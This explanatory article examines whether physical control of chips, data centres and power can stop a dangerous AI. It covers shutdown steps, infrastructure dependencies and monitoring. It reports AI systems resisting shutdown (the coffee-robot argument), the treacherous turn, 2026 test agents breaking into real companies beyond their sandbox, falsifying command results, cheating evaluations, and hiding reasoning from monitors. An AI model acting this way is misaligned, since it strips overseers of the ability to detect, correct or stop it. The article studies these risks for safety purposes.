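# Physical control of data centres and hardware as a safeguard against advanced AI

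## The argument that AI can be switched off, and what it assumes

Physical control of artificial intelligence (AI) means people's control over the chips that run it, the buildings that house those chips, and the power lines and network cables that serve them. Many people see this control as a last defence against an AI system that turns dangerous. At the core of a modern AI system is a model, a file of numbers called weights, which has effects only while chips calculate with it. They argue that people can always switch the system off because people own the chips, guard them and pay for their electricity.

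The argument that AI can be switched off rests on true premises, but they are not enough to establish its conclusion. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), the argument also assumes that people identify the danger in time, trace it to machines within their reach, and interrupt it without creating an even greater hazard. Sienicki and Sienicki grant that these conditions often hold. An operator who knows where a model is running can disconnect it, revoke its permissions or shut down the hardware. Problems arise when the dangerous activity extends beyond one model or one machine.

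### Models, machines and the people who run them

Developers produce weights by training a model, which means feeding it enormous amounts of data and adjusting these numbers until its output improves. Training takes vast amounts of compute (the chips and machines on which AI runs) and happens in data centres, large buildings full of computers with their own power and cooling equipment. In the Nautilus interview *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday gives the example of the Stargate facility in Texas, where OpenAI trained its model GPT-6 Astra.

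Running a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks, called serving or inference, takes far less compute than training it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, concludes that a system could therefore run in many more places than could have trained it, and that those places are smaller and harder to spot. Closing the site that trained a model does not stop copies running at other sites.

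Control over switching off an AI system is sometimes split between companies, because the company that runs the data centre (the operator) is often not the one that made the model (the developer). The developer can stop serving the model through software and leave the data centre running, which is a model-level shutdown. The operator can turn off the machines themselves, which is a facility-level shutdown. Both are kill switches in the broad sense of prepared means of stopping an AI system quickly, but there is no master switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that companies can turn off individual servers, but the strongest systems run across many computers at once.

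What an AI system can do before someone switches it off depends on how people have set it up. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. An agent is a model set up to take actions on computers over many steps with little supervision. The software around it may provide tools, a memory and a way to keep working unattended. The same weights can run as either a chatbot or an agent.

A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. A badly specified goal is enough to cause this; the system need not be conscious or malicious. Loss of control means that human oversight no longer adequately constrains a system, and a rogue AI is one that acts outside human control and against human intentions. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, distinguish alignment from control because either can fail without the other. People can correct a misaligned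 system after the first harm, and prevent more, only if they still control it. A power switch is solely a means of control. It gives people time to work on the system's aims but does not change them.

### From Turing to Bostrom

The idea that AI can be switched off is about as old as the electronic computer. In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk on BBC radio, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) imagined machines that thought better than people and mentioned that people might keep them subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He did not ask whether this would work, but said that even if it did, humanity would feel "greatly humbled". In another talk from about the same time, which Druzin and colleagues quote, Turing expected machines to take control at some stage.

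A decade later, Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a machine might finish its task long before anyone understood how it was doing it, so criticism would come too late. He compared this to a driver who brakes only after the car has hit a wall. In *Cybernetics* (1961), he wrote that people had repeatedly told him learning machines posed no new danger because their owners could turn them off. He replied that owners could do this effectively only if they knew whether "the danger point has come", and that they might not know.

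The fullest early treatment is *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. He considered how the makers of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could limit it in advance. The philosopher John Danaher, in a summary for the technology think tank IEET, describes two forms of what Bostrom called boxing. Physical containment puts the system in a sealed environment and lets it act on the world only through chosen channels. Informational containment restricts the information that flows in and out, in the extreme case to typed questions with yes-or-no answers. Bostrom also considered tripwires, which *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) summarises as triggers that shut a system down automatically if it becomes too dangerous.

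Bostrom thought these measures were useful but could fail. A physically isolated machine might still communicate in a way nobody had thought of, such as through radio signals from its own circuits. It could also manipulate the people who pass questions in and answers out, a risk already explored in role-playing exercises known as AI-box experiments. Isolation makes a system less useful, so its sponsors have a reason to end it. Developers whose system keeps setting off tripwires may also grow impatient and weaken them.

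*Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, quotes the science writer Brian Clegg, who felt that Bostrom had given too little thought to pulling the plug by hand, if necessary at the power station. In a 2015 TED talk, Bostrom gave what became the standard reply. He said that chimpanzees had reasons to switch humanity off but never did, because humans anticipate threats and plan around them. A superintelligent system could do the same, much better. He added that society may come to depend on a system too heavily to stop it, and asked where the off switch to the internet was.

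The chimpanzee comparison shows that a less capable party can lose control of a more capable one, but not that people will, since chimpanzees never built humans or owned the machinery that kept humans alive. A comment on the forum LessWrong, *Bostrom should modify his standard reply*, accepted Bostrom's answer but added that even a perfect box protects only against the system inside it, and somebody else may build another system and release it on purpose.

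Druzin and colleagues later listed four obstacles to unplugging an advanced system: it might resist, it might spread copies of itself, critical infrastructure might depend on it, or it might conceal its abilities until it is too late. They concede that these obstacles may never arise, but claim that nobody can guarantee they won't.

The usual argument that a machine would resist being switched off uses the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so its task gives it a reason to disable the switch, and almost any other definite goal would do the same. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) starts from this argument and tries to reverse the incentive by giving the system the goal of being shut down. The paper acknowledges that this has its own dangers, since a system might pursue shutdown by destructive means.

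The coffee argument identifies an incentive to resist being switched off, but it does not establish whether a given system plans towards a fixed goal, recognises the incentive or has the means to act on it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, contends that the existing arguments and theorems need substantial extra assumptions and evidence before they can support fears of an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise deny that every capable system must seek power or resist intervention. Resistance is therefore possible and worth preparing for, but its likelihood is disputed.

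### Two tests for a safeguard

A safeguard is meaningful if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe or reduces its scale, even if it doesn't work every time. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides catastrophic incidents into those where regaining control is extremely costly and those where it is impossible. A shutdown that comes late or also takes down useful services may still be worth having if control can be regained, but if it can't, only what people did beforehand can help.

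The answer also depends on how capable the AI system is and whether it is trying to defeat the measure. One case is a faulty or moderately capable system that is not trying to do so. Fortune (2026) reports a small example. Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure that AI agents behave, saw her own agent start deleting her emails in bulk. She told it several times to stop, but it carried on until she shut it down. Yue saw the damage as it happened, knew where the agent was running and needed nobody's permission to stop it. In a larger incident, any of these advantages might be missing.

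The other test is whether the measure works against a capable system that is trying to defeat it. There is little evidence on this, and Axios reports that researchers do not yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them. A measure can work against a faulty system and fail against a determined one, and much of the disagreement over the off switch comes from confusing the two cases. Clegg's argument about the power station is a good answer to a malfunction, but Bostrom's chimpanzee analogy concerns an opponent that expects the power to be cut.

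Real cases may fall in between. Colgan and colleagues think people would most want to cut the power in a middle range, where a moderately dangerous system runs on hardware they can identify. But even the agent in their illustration gives its owner falsified logs.

### The steps of a shutdown

Stopping a system for good takes five steps:

1. Notice: a person or an automatic monitor recognises that the system must stop.
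2. Locate: someone finds the machines on which it is running.
3. Decide: someone with the authority to stop those machines gives the order.
4. Execute: the machines stop.
5. Keep it off: nobody restarts the system, and no copy carries on elsewhere.

The fourth step, cutting the power, may be the easiest. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting a system down as technically fairly straightforward as long as it remains confined to data centres. In the paper's optimistic scenario, a rogue AI has spread to only a few sites that the authorities can easily find. The fifth step, stopping the process that the system is part of, is easy to forget. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish this from stopping a component, since the process may continue through other systems or through people who have already acted on the component's output.

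Wiener's driver shows why the steps must also be fast. Start a clock when the system begins to act dangerously, and let T be the time it needs to establish itself on machines that nobody is about to switch off. Then a shutdown can contain it only if

time to notice + time to locate + time to decide + time to execute < T.

Colgan and colleagues give much the same condition as a limit on their own analysis. They say that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. They add that some agents already seem able to move rapidly to almost any device.

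In an invented example, the staff need six hours to notice a problem, two to locate the machines, twelve to decide and one to carry out the shutdown, or 21 hours in all. They can stop the system in time if it needs three days to set itself up elsewhere, but not if it needs ten hours. A faster power switch would not help in the second case, because the other steps alone take twenty hours. However, the steps can overlap. Sienicki and Sienicki note that automatic limits can act on a warning sign before any human understands the problem. Even a shutdown that happens in time does not undo any harm the system has already done.

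Nobody knows these times in advance, so it also helps to think in probabilities. The chance that the machines stop in time is the chance of noticing, multiplied by the chance of locating the system given that someone has noticed, and so on down the chain. Suppose these chances are 0.9 for noticing, 0.8 for locating, 0.7 for deciding and 0.9 for executing. Then

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.45.

Although each step is more likely than not to succeed, the shutdown as a whole has only a 0.45 chance of working. Adding a 0.9 chance of keeping the system off would lower this to about 0.41. A perfect power switch would raise the original 0.45 only to 0.50, while improving the decision step's chance of success from 0.7 to 0.9 would raise it to 0.58.

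### When failures come together

Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps have succeeded. The steps need not be independent, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out about the same rule in another calculation. It is a mistake, however, to measure each step in a separate drill and multiply the results. If the four figures above came from separate drills, the true chance of overall success could be anywhere from 0.3, if the failures never coincided, to 0.7, if they coincided as much as possible.

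An adversarial system makes shutdown less likely to succeed because it can lower the chance of success at each step. Colgan and colleagues describe a series of responses in which cutting the power comes last. The earlier responses can fail because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, because the system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or because people can't agree quickly enough that control has been lost. These failures are very unlikely to all happen at once by accident, but a capable system could bring them about by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people in charge. Colgan and colleagues therefore call the combination "the situation an adversarial system would try to arrange". If such a system cut the chance of success at each of the four steps to one half, the chance that all four succeeded would fall from 0.45 to about 0.06.

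Backup switches add much less protection when they can all fail for the same reason. If three kill switches each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a thousand attempts. But if all three rely on the same monitoring, and half of each switch's failures happen because an AI system has corrupted that monitoring, they will fail together about once in twenty attempts, or some fifty times as often. A fourth switch that relied on the same monitoring would hardly change that figure.

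## What AI systems need from human-run infrastructure

A large AI system needs a continuous supply of electricity. Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, which cooling equipment has to carry away. The system also needs network connections to reach its users and tools. Over longer periods it needs technicians to repair its machines, new chips to replace old ones, and money to pay for everything else. At present people supply all of these. The strongest case for physical control is that people have to withhold only one of them, because the system needs them all.

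Losing some of these supplies matters within seconds, while losing others matters only after years. The times in the table are rough orders of magnitude and assume that people withdraw one supply and keep providing the rest.

| What the system needs | What happens if people withdraw it | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | The machines stop at once, unless batteries and generators take over | Data centre operator, electricity company, grid operator |
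| Cooling | The chips overheat and shut down within minutes | Data centre operator, water supplier |
| Networks | The machines keep calculating but immediately lose contact with the outside | Data centre operator, telecoms companies |
| Money | Suppliers cut off service after weeks or months of unpaid bills | Customers, investors, the developer |
| Repair staff | Capacity shrinks over months or years, or sooner if the cooling or power equipment breaks | Data centre operator, contractors |
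| Replacement chips | The system stops growing at once, but existing chips last for years | Chip designers, manufacturers, toolmakers |

Only the top three rows are much use in an emergency. The others limit how long a system could last if people stopped cooperating with it altogether.

Several parties can each stop the system, including the data centre operator, the electricity company and the cloud company that rents out the machines. This adds protection, but less if they all rely on the same warning before acting. The system may also have a substitute for whatever one of them withholds, such as machines at another site.

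### Why hardware is easier to control than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments could regulate AI through its hardware because compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain. Data, algorithms and trained models mostly lack these properties, because anyone who obtains them can easily copy them.

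Detectability means that outsiders can find large collections of chips. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon supercomputer with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A server with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the servers alone need

20,000 ÷ 8 × 10.2 kW = 25,500 kW,

or more than 25 megawatts (MW), about as much as tens of thousands of American homes. A data centre on this scale can cover several football fields, and its owner needs permits, cooling plant and a large power connection. Owners could still hide one underground or inside another industrial site. Satellite images also cannot show which models a building is running, so the authorities would need the owner to monitor its customers and report on them.

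Excludability matters most for an off switch. Whoever has a chip can prevent others from using it, most simply by unplugging it. If a hacker gains access to the chip, the owner can cut off that access after noticing the intrusion. But a thief who copies a model's weights keeps the copy whatever happens to the original. Sastry and colleagues compare this with the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.

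Quantifiability means that people can count chips and measure their speed and memory. A regulator can therefore estimate what a site can do, or how much of a developer's computing capacity a shutdown would remove. No comparable measure exists for the talent of a developer's staff.

Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and most come from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC relies on machines that print extremely fine patterns with ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so competitors cannot catch up quickly. In 2024 Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data centre GPUs, the type of chip that most AI systems use. These companies and their governments have great power over the future supply of chips, but much less over chips already in use, unless those chips need a renewable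 licence to keep working.

The argument applies mainly to large amounts of compute. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy of a model may take only a few dozen chips. Because such copies are hard to find, Sastry and colleagues want governments to regulate the development of models as well as their use. Physical control is strongest over a system that is in training or serving millions of users, and weakest over a single copy in an unknown location.

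### Chips, sites and power in 2026

The amount of AI hardware has grown greatly since 2024, but its ownership has become more concentrated. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google holds around a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022. About three quarters of Google's compute comes from chips it designed itself, so it depends less on Nvidia than the other four do.

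Most developers of the strongest models do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on the large cloud companies. A cloud company could therefore stop a model even if the developer refused to, and a handful of companies could physically stop most of the world's large-scale AI.

The largest sites are also few and conspicuous. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first, with about 1,037 MW for its computing hardware in November 2026. That is about forty times the power of the supercomputer in the 2024 example, and more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 824 MW. About four in five of these estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The power of the largest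 site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and a Microsoft site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

Epoch AI has counted 99 such sites with a total capacity of 20.4 gigawatts (GW), nearly twice the peak demand of New York City. Its database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute in early December 2026, though the true share could plausibly be from 30% to 79%. The rest is at sites it has not catalogued, many of them probably smaller. A government that switched off every site on the list might therefore leave half of the world's AI compute running.

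Nobody has published an exact count of the sites that could train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), but power use gives a rough ceiling. The Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI estimated in a report covered by Latitude Media that training one such model took 100 to 150 MW at the time. All AI compute used tens of gigawatts in mid-2026, comparable to New York state's peak demand of around 31 GW. If all of that power went to sites using 100 to 150 MW each, there would be only two or three hundred of them. The real number is probably lower, because the biggest sites use several times as much power and many others use less than 100 MW.

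The same report projects that a single training run will need more than 4 GW by 2030. No site that Epoch AI lists, including those under construction, is that large, so developers would have to build larger sites or split the training between several. Sastry and colleagues warn that training spread over many data centres would be harder to detect.

Most of the sites that Epoch AI tracks are in the United States, partly because it covers other countries less thoroughly. But the largest American sites also appear to be bigger than those elsewhere. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, for example, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. American companies and authorities therefore have most of the physical control over the largest data centres.

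### Survival dependencies

Gruetzemacher uses the term "survival dependencies" for the infrastructure that an advanced AI system needs to survive and operate. He lists five kinds: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production, and power generation and distribution. A system operating around the world would need all five, but it could survive in one region with only some of them. People can contain a system by attacking these dependencies.

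The list is ordered roughly by how much damage a shutdown would do to everyone else, which is least for closing data centres and greatest for cutting the power supply. Gruetzemacher therefore reserves shutting down power and production for the worst emergencies.

Gruetzemacher's list includes robots but not technicians, so it describes a future system that has replaced much of the human labour AI relies on today. In 2026 humans still do most of the work those robots would do, which gives people a means of control that such a system would remove.

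He also points out that attacking a dependency works only if the authorities can reach the infrastructure, and a sophisticated system may have moved to consumer devices that they cannot easily target. Even a contained system may only be dormant, and could start again when services return.

Gruetzemacher proposes deliberately preserving these dependencies. Robots could have hardware that requires regular cryptographic permission from human-controlled infrastructure. Power plants could keep a physical shutdown mechanism that no cyberattack can bypass, and restarting them could require two people on site. These measures rely on physical and mathematical limits that apply to any intelligence, so people would not need to outwit the AI system. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that experts would need to work out much more technical detail. A robot's permission check would achieve little if the people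 issuing the permissions were working for the system.

### How long the machines last without repairs

Large computer systems break down often. Meta recorded 466 interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its technical report on a family of language models. It had planned 47 of them. The other 419 came about once every three hours, and Meta attributed roughly 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. At the same rate per chip, a system with 100,000 chips would have an unplanned interruption about every half hour. Those chips are now an older generation, and newer ones may be more or less reliable.

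An AI system would not necessarily collapse within hours if its technicians walked out. Software handled nearly all of the interruptions during Meta's training run, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. Training is also unusually fragile, because thousands of chips work in step and one fault can halt them all. Copies of a finished model run on much smaller groups of chips, and when one group fails the others can continue.

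A rough calculation suggests that half of the chips would still work after about four years if nobody repaired anything, each of Meta's 419 unplanned interruptions permanently removed one chip, and failures stayed proportional to the number of working chips. If each fault instead disabled a whole server with eight chips, half would be gone after about six months. Pumps, transformers and power stations would probably fail before then, since they need maintenance too. A walkout by repair staff is therefore a serious threat to a system that has to last for decades, but it would take far too long to stop one that can do its damage in a week.

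Robots could eventually take over the repairs. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, debate how close robots are to doing so. Cotra says manufacturers already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but she agrees that they are not very useful yet.

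Lee attributes robots' limitations to their bodies. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply the right force, while robots still struggle to pick things up without crushing them. He adds that a robot is uneconomic if its elbow motor wears out after a week. He expects companies to use specialised machines for 95% to 99% of a job and hire people for the rest. In a data centre, software might restart a server and a machine might swap a standard part, while a technician traces a damaged cable or repairs a leaking pipe.

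Cotra suspects that the main obstacle is the robots' limited intelligence. If she is right, a better AI model could quickly make many existing robots useful, and the need for technicians could shrink much faster than we would expect from the pace of robot manufacturing.

### From dependence to control

An AI system that needs people has a reason not to destroy them. This protects people against extinction while the dependence lasts, but it does not put them in charge. An employer depends on its workers and still gives them orders. People can turn dependence into control only if they are able to withdraw their support, know that they should, and do it together.

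*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025), a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined the link between dependence and extinction. According to Michael Vermeer's Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, his team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove this using scenarios involving nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate.

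The researchers found no plausible way for an AI system to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They could not rule out extinction from an engineered disease, although even one that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and isolated communities would try to protect themselves. Industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide could make the Earth uninhabitable, but it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in producing them.

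In all three scenarios, an AI system would need the aim of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. The last is a serious obstacle. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the study's finding that the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" as a pandemic killed the people who run it. The system would then fail before it could reach the remaining survivors. Vermeer still thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

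The study shows that dependence is a strong barrier to extinction, but it did not examine whether an AI system could take control and keep people alive. The Existential Risk Observatory made this objection in its reply to RAND. An AI already in control could order people to do whatever it needed, and would have no reason to hurry to replace its maintainers. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly distinguish the permanent loss of human influence from extinction, and say it may happen gradually, without any disaster.

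Lee accepts part of this objection, though he doubts that AI will soon do without people. He can imagine a society in which an AI makes all the important decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. He thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do. He hopes people would refuse to live this way.

How hard it would be for an AI system to overcome people's refusal to work depends partly on how many people it needs. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, from miners to power station workers. An AI that had to force so many people to work would need something like the power of a state. If automation reduced the number to a few thousand, a small group of coerced or willing helpers could be enough. A large workforce does not guarantee human control, because most workers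 could not stop an AI system by themselves. A strike at one mine would hardly affect the system for years, whereas a few technicians at the right data centre could stop part of it immediately.

The best argument against an AI takeover combines this dependence with the slow pace of change in the physical world. Lee points out that much of the knowledge behind chipmaking exists only in the heads of experienced workers. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. The same problem would recur in mines, power stations and many other workplaces, often in remote locations. Even robots that work well spread slowly. Six years before the debate, Lee saw delivery robots that seemed ready for wide use, and they are still not everywhere. On this view, an AI that turned on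 people early would destroy its own means of survival, while one that waited would have to hide its aims for decades from people who could still switch it off.

Cotra replies that companies have strong commercial reasons to automate chip factories, and would train AI systems on the knowledge that Lee describes. More intelligent systems might also work out unfamiliar tasks by trial and error, or invent a technology that makes humanoid robots unnecessary. She thinks it more likely than not that, within ten years, AI will be able to sustain and expand itself without people. Lee gives this less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

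Lee's argument is persuasive about the near future, because nobody has yet come close to automating the whole chain from mine to data centre. It is a weaker reason to expect people to stay in control, since an AI could exploit human labour long before it could replace it. Better evidence of AI's dependence on people could come from Cotra's proposal to map every stage of AI production, count the people each stage still needs, and track how quickly that number falls.

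## Noticing that a system must be stopped

A shutdown switch helps only if a warning leads someone to use it. Operators could catch more of the dangerous systems by acting on weaker signs, but they would also stop more harmless ones or spend more time checking false alarms.

In 2026, Anthropic searched its records for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. The scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed these and found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, but nothing else as serious. The four incidents covered seven test runs, about one for every 1.3 million flagged transcripts. People cannot read that many transcripts, so they rely on software, often another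 AI model, to select which ones to read.

### What operators can see

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A system can falsify some kinds of evidence much more easily than others.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Could the AI system falsify it? |
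|---|---|---|
| The model's written reasoning | Its plans, if it writes them down | Yes, because it produces the text itself |
| Logs of its actions | Commands, files and accounts it used | Yes, if it can reach the logs or the software that records them |
| Network traffic | Connections to unexpected places | It can disguise their purpose, but can't easily hide them from equipment it does not control |
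| Power use | How hard the machines are working | Not easily, if the meter is separate |
| Complaints from outsiders | Harm that has already happened | Not easily, but victims may not notice the harm or know whom to tell |

The most informative evidence tends to be the easiest to falsify. Readings from a separate power meter are hard to falsify, but an agent stealing passwords may use as much electricity as one fixing software.

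Colgan and colleagues imagined an agent that gave its owner falsified logs. A cruder version of this happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts from the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that more than 7% of the transcripts contained command results that agents had deliberately falsified.

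These were all easy to spot, and the investigators saw no agent succeed in altering the original record. The agents were mostly trying to fool the software that scored their test, and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. However, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Logs are therefore most trustworthy when they are stored on a machine that the monitored system cannot reach.

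Evidence must also arrive in time to act on it. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) covers a study of how AI companies monitor the agents that write their software. OpenAI uses an AI model to review about 99.9% of the agents' work, roughly 30 minutes later. At Anthropic, people read around 30 summaries a week. Both companies review a session only after it has ended, so they may discover a problem but cannot interrupt it. The study also found no public record of who at these companies has the authority to pause or restrict a model.

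### Why a dangerous system might look safe

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a deeper problem he called the treacherous turn. A misaligned system that understands its situation has a reason to behave well while people can still switch it off. It would pursue its real aims only once they no longer could, so its good behaviour until then would not be evidence that its aims were good.

Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a new system is misaligned, and that an aligned system passes a safety test 95% of the time. If a misaligned system would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to

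(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.02.

If a misaligned system would behave well on purpose during tests, and so pass 95% of the time, just as an aligned system would, then a 10% chance that a system is misaligned stays at 10% however many tests it passes.

The usual reply is that AI systems will become skilled at deception gradually, so less capable or less careful systems will misbehave first and get caught, which will warn people about later ones. A good deal of evidence now supports this. According to The Decoder, METR reported in May 2026 on 44 incidents in which AI agents running on models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI deliberately acted against their users' intentions and, in some cases, tried to hide what they had done.

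Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran five leading models through 475 tests each and caught all five cheating. How often a model cheated did not depend on how capable it was. When AISI asked about the cheating afterwards, the models admitted it less than half the time, though AISI does not think they were trying to deceive anyone.

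These findings support the reply for current models, but a list of known incidents cannot include any that a system successfully hid. Early warnings also help only if developers fix the cause. If they just train away the misbehaviour they can see, they may produce a system that misbehaves only where nobody is looking. One of the people who investigated the Hugging Face attack wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and might be the last.

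### Break-ins during tests in 2026

Developers test a model's hacking skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can attack invented companies without harming real ones. They often turn off the public version's safeguards to find out what the model can do. In 2026, models from four developers reached real outside systems during such tests.

Anthropic's four incidents all happened in exercises built by the testing firm Irregular. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its invented target. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and an internal research model broke into an unrelated company. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had also broken into outside systems in January.

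Nobody noticed these incidents while they were happening. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began looking for incidents on 23 July because OpenAI had just disclosed one of its own. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had found three incidents by the next, the earliest from April. It was able to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the break-in. The search missed the January incident, which Anthropic found only in August.

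No person stopped these runs. Mythos 5's session timed out while it was preparing a second malicious package. The software repository's security system had removed the first one within about an hour. The research model stopped on its own after realising that its target was real, but this may have been luck, since it usually carried on when Anthropic replayed parts of the run. Opus 4.7 also realised that its target was real but kept attacking.

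OpenAI had several warnings before it acted. Its technical report on the Hugging Face incident gives these dates:

- **26 May:** Around this date, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test need not stop.
- **5 July:** After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal server. They took it offline, and the tests resumed two days later.
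- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face, which publicly disclosed a security incident on 16 July.
- **19 July:** Another alert revealed suspicious activity inside OpenAI.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected this activity with the Hugging Face break-in and stopped the tests.
- **23–29 July:** OpenAI shut down the models involved, including one version that it had at first overlooked.

The alert that exposed the break-in came eight days after it started, but OpenAI began containing it only about a day later. Misjudgement contributed to the delay. On 27 June the security tool worked and staff correctly identified the source, but they did not think the problem was serious enough to stop the test. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not yet understand how significant the messages between agents were.

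OpenAI had a second case. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that Irregular had made the same configuration mistake with some of OpenAI's models, which then hacked a real target.

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes this incident, too, to a configuration error. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full account, but did not say who noticed the break-in, how long that took or how the run ended.

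Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular told the affected developers about the problem in late July, about two months later. Google said that Gemini had stopped itself in each case before doing further damage. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*, Google notified the authorities. It confirmed the break-ins publicly only in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them.

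These delays are worrying because the models were not trying hard to hide from people. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, and the agents in OpenAI's case mostly targeted the scoring software. A system that tried to hide could presumably take longer to find.

However, much of the delay came from weak monitoring, which developers can improve. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI ended its own test runs within about an hour of a security alert. In one of those runs, a model had pressured a software maintainer. When Anthropic tried its newer monitors on its own incidents, the ones that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

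Another of Anthropic's new monitors, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated. Nobody had falsified the record. Anthropic later showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. A monitor can therefore fail by trusting a model whose reasoning is biased.

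### Monitoring is becoming harder

In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how people's ability to oversee AI was likely to change. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

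One of these properties is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so a monitor can read it. AISI tested this with mathematics problems, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only six-minute problems. Newer models were also better at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

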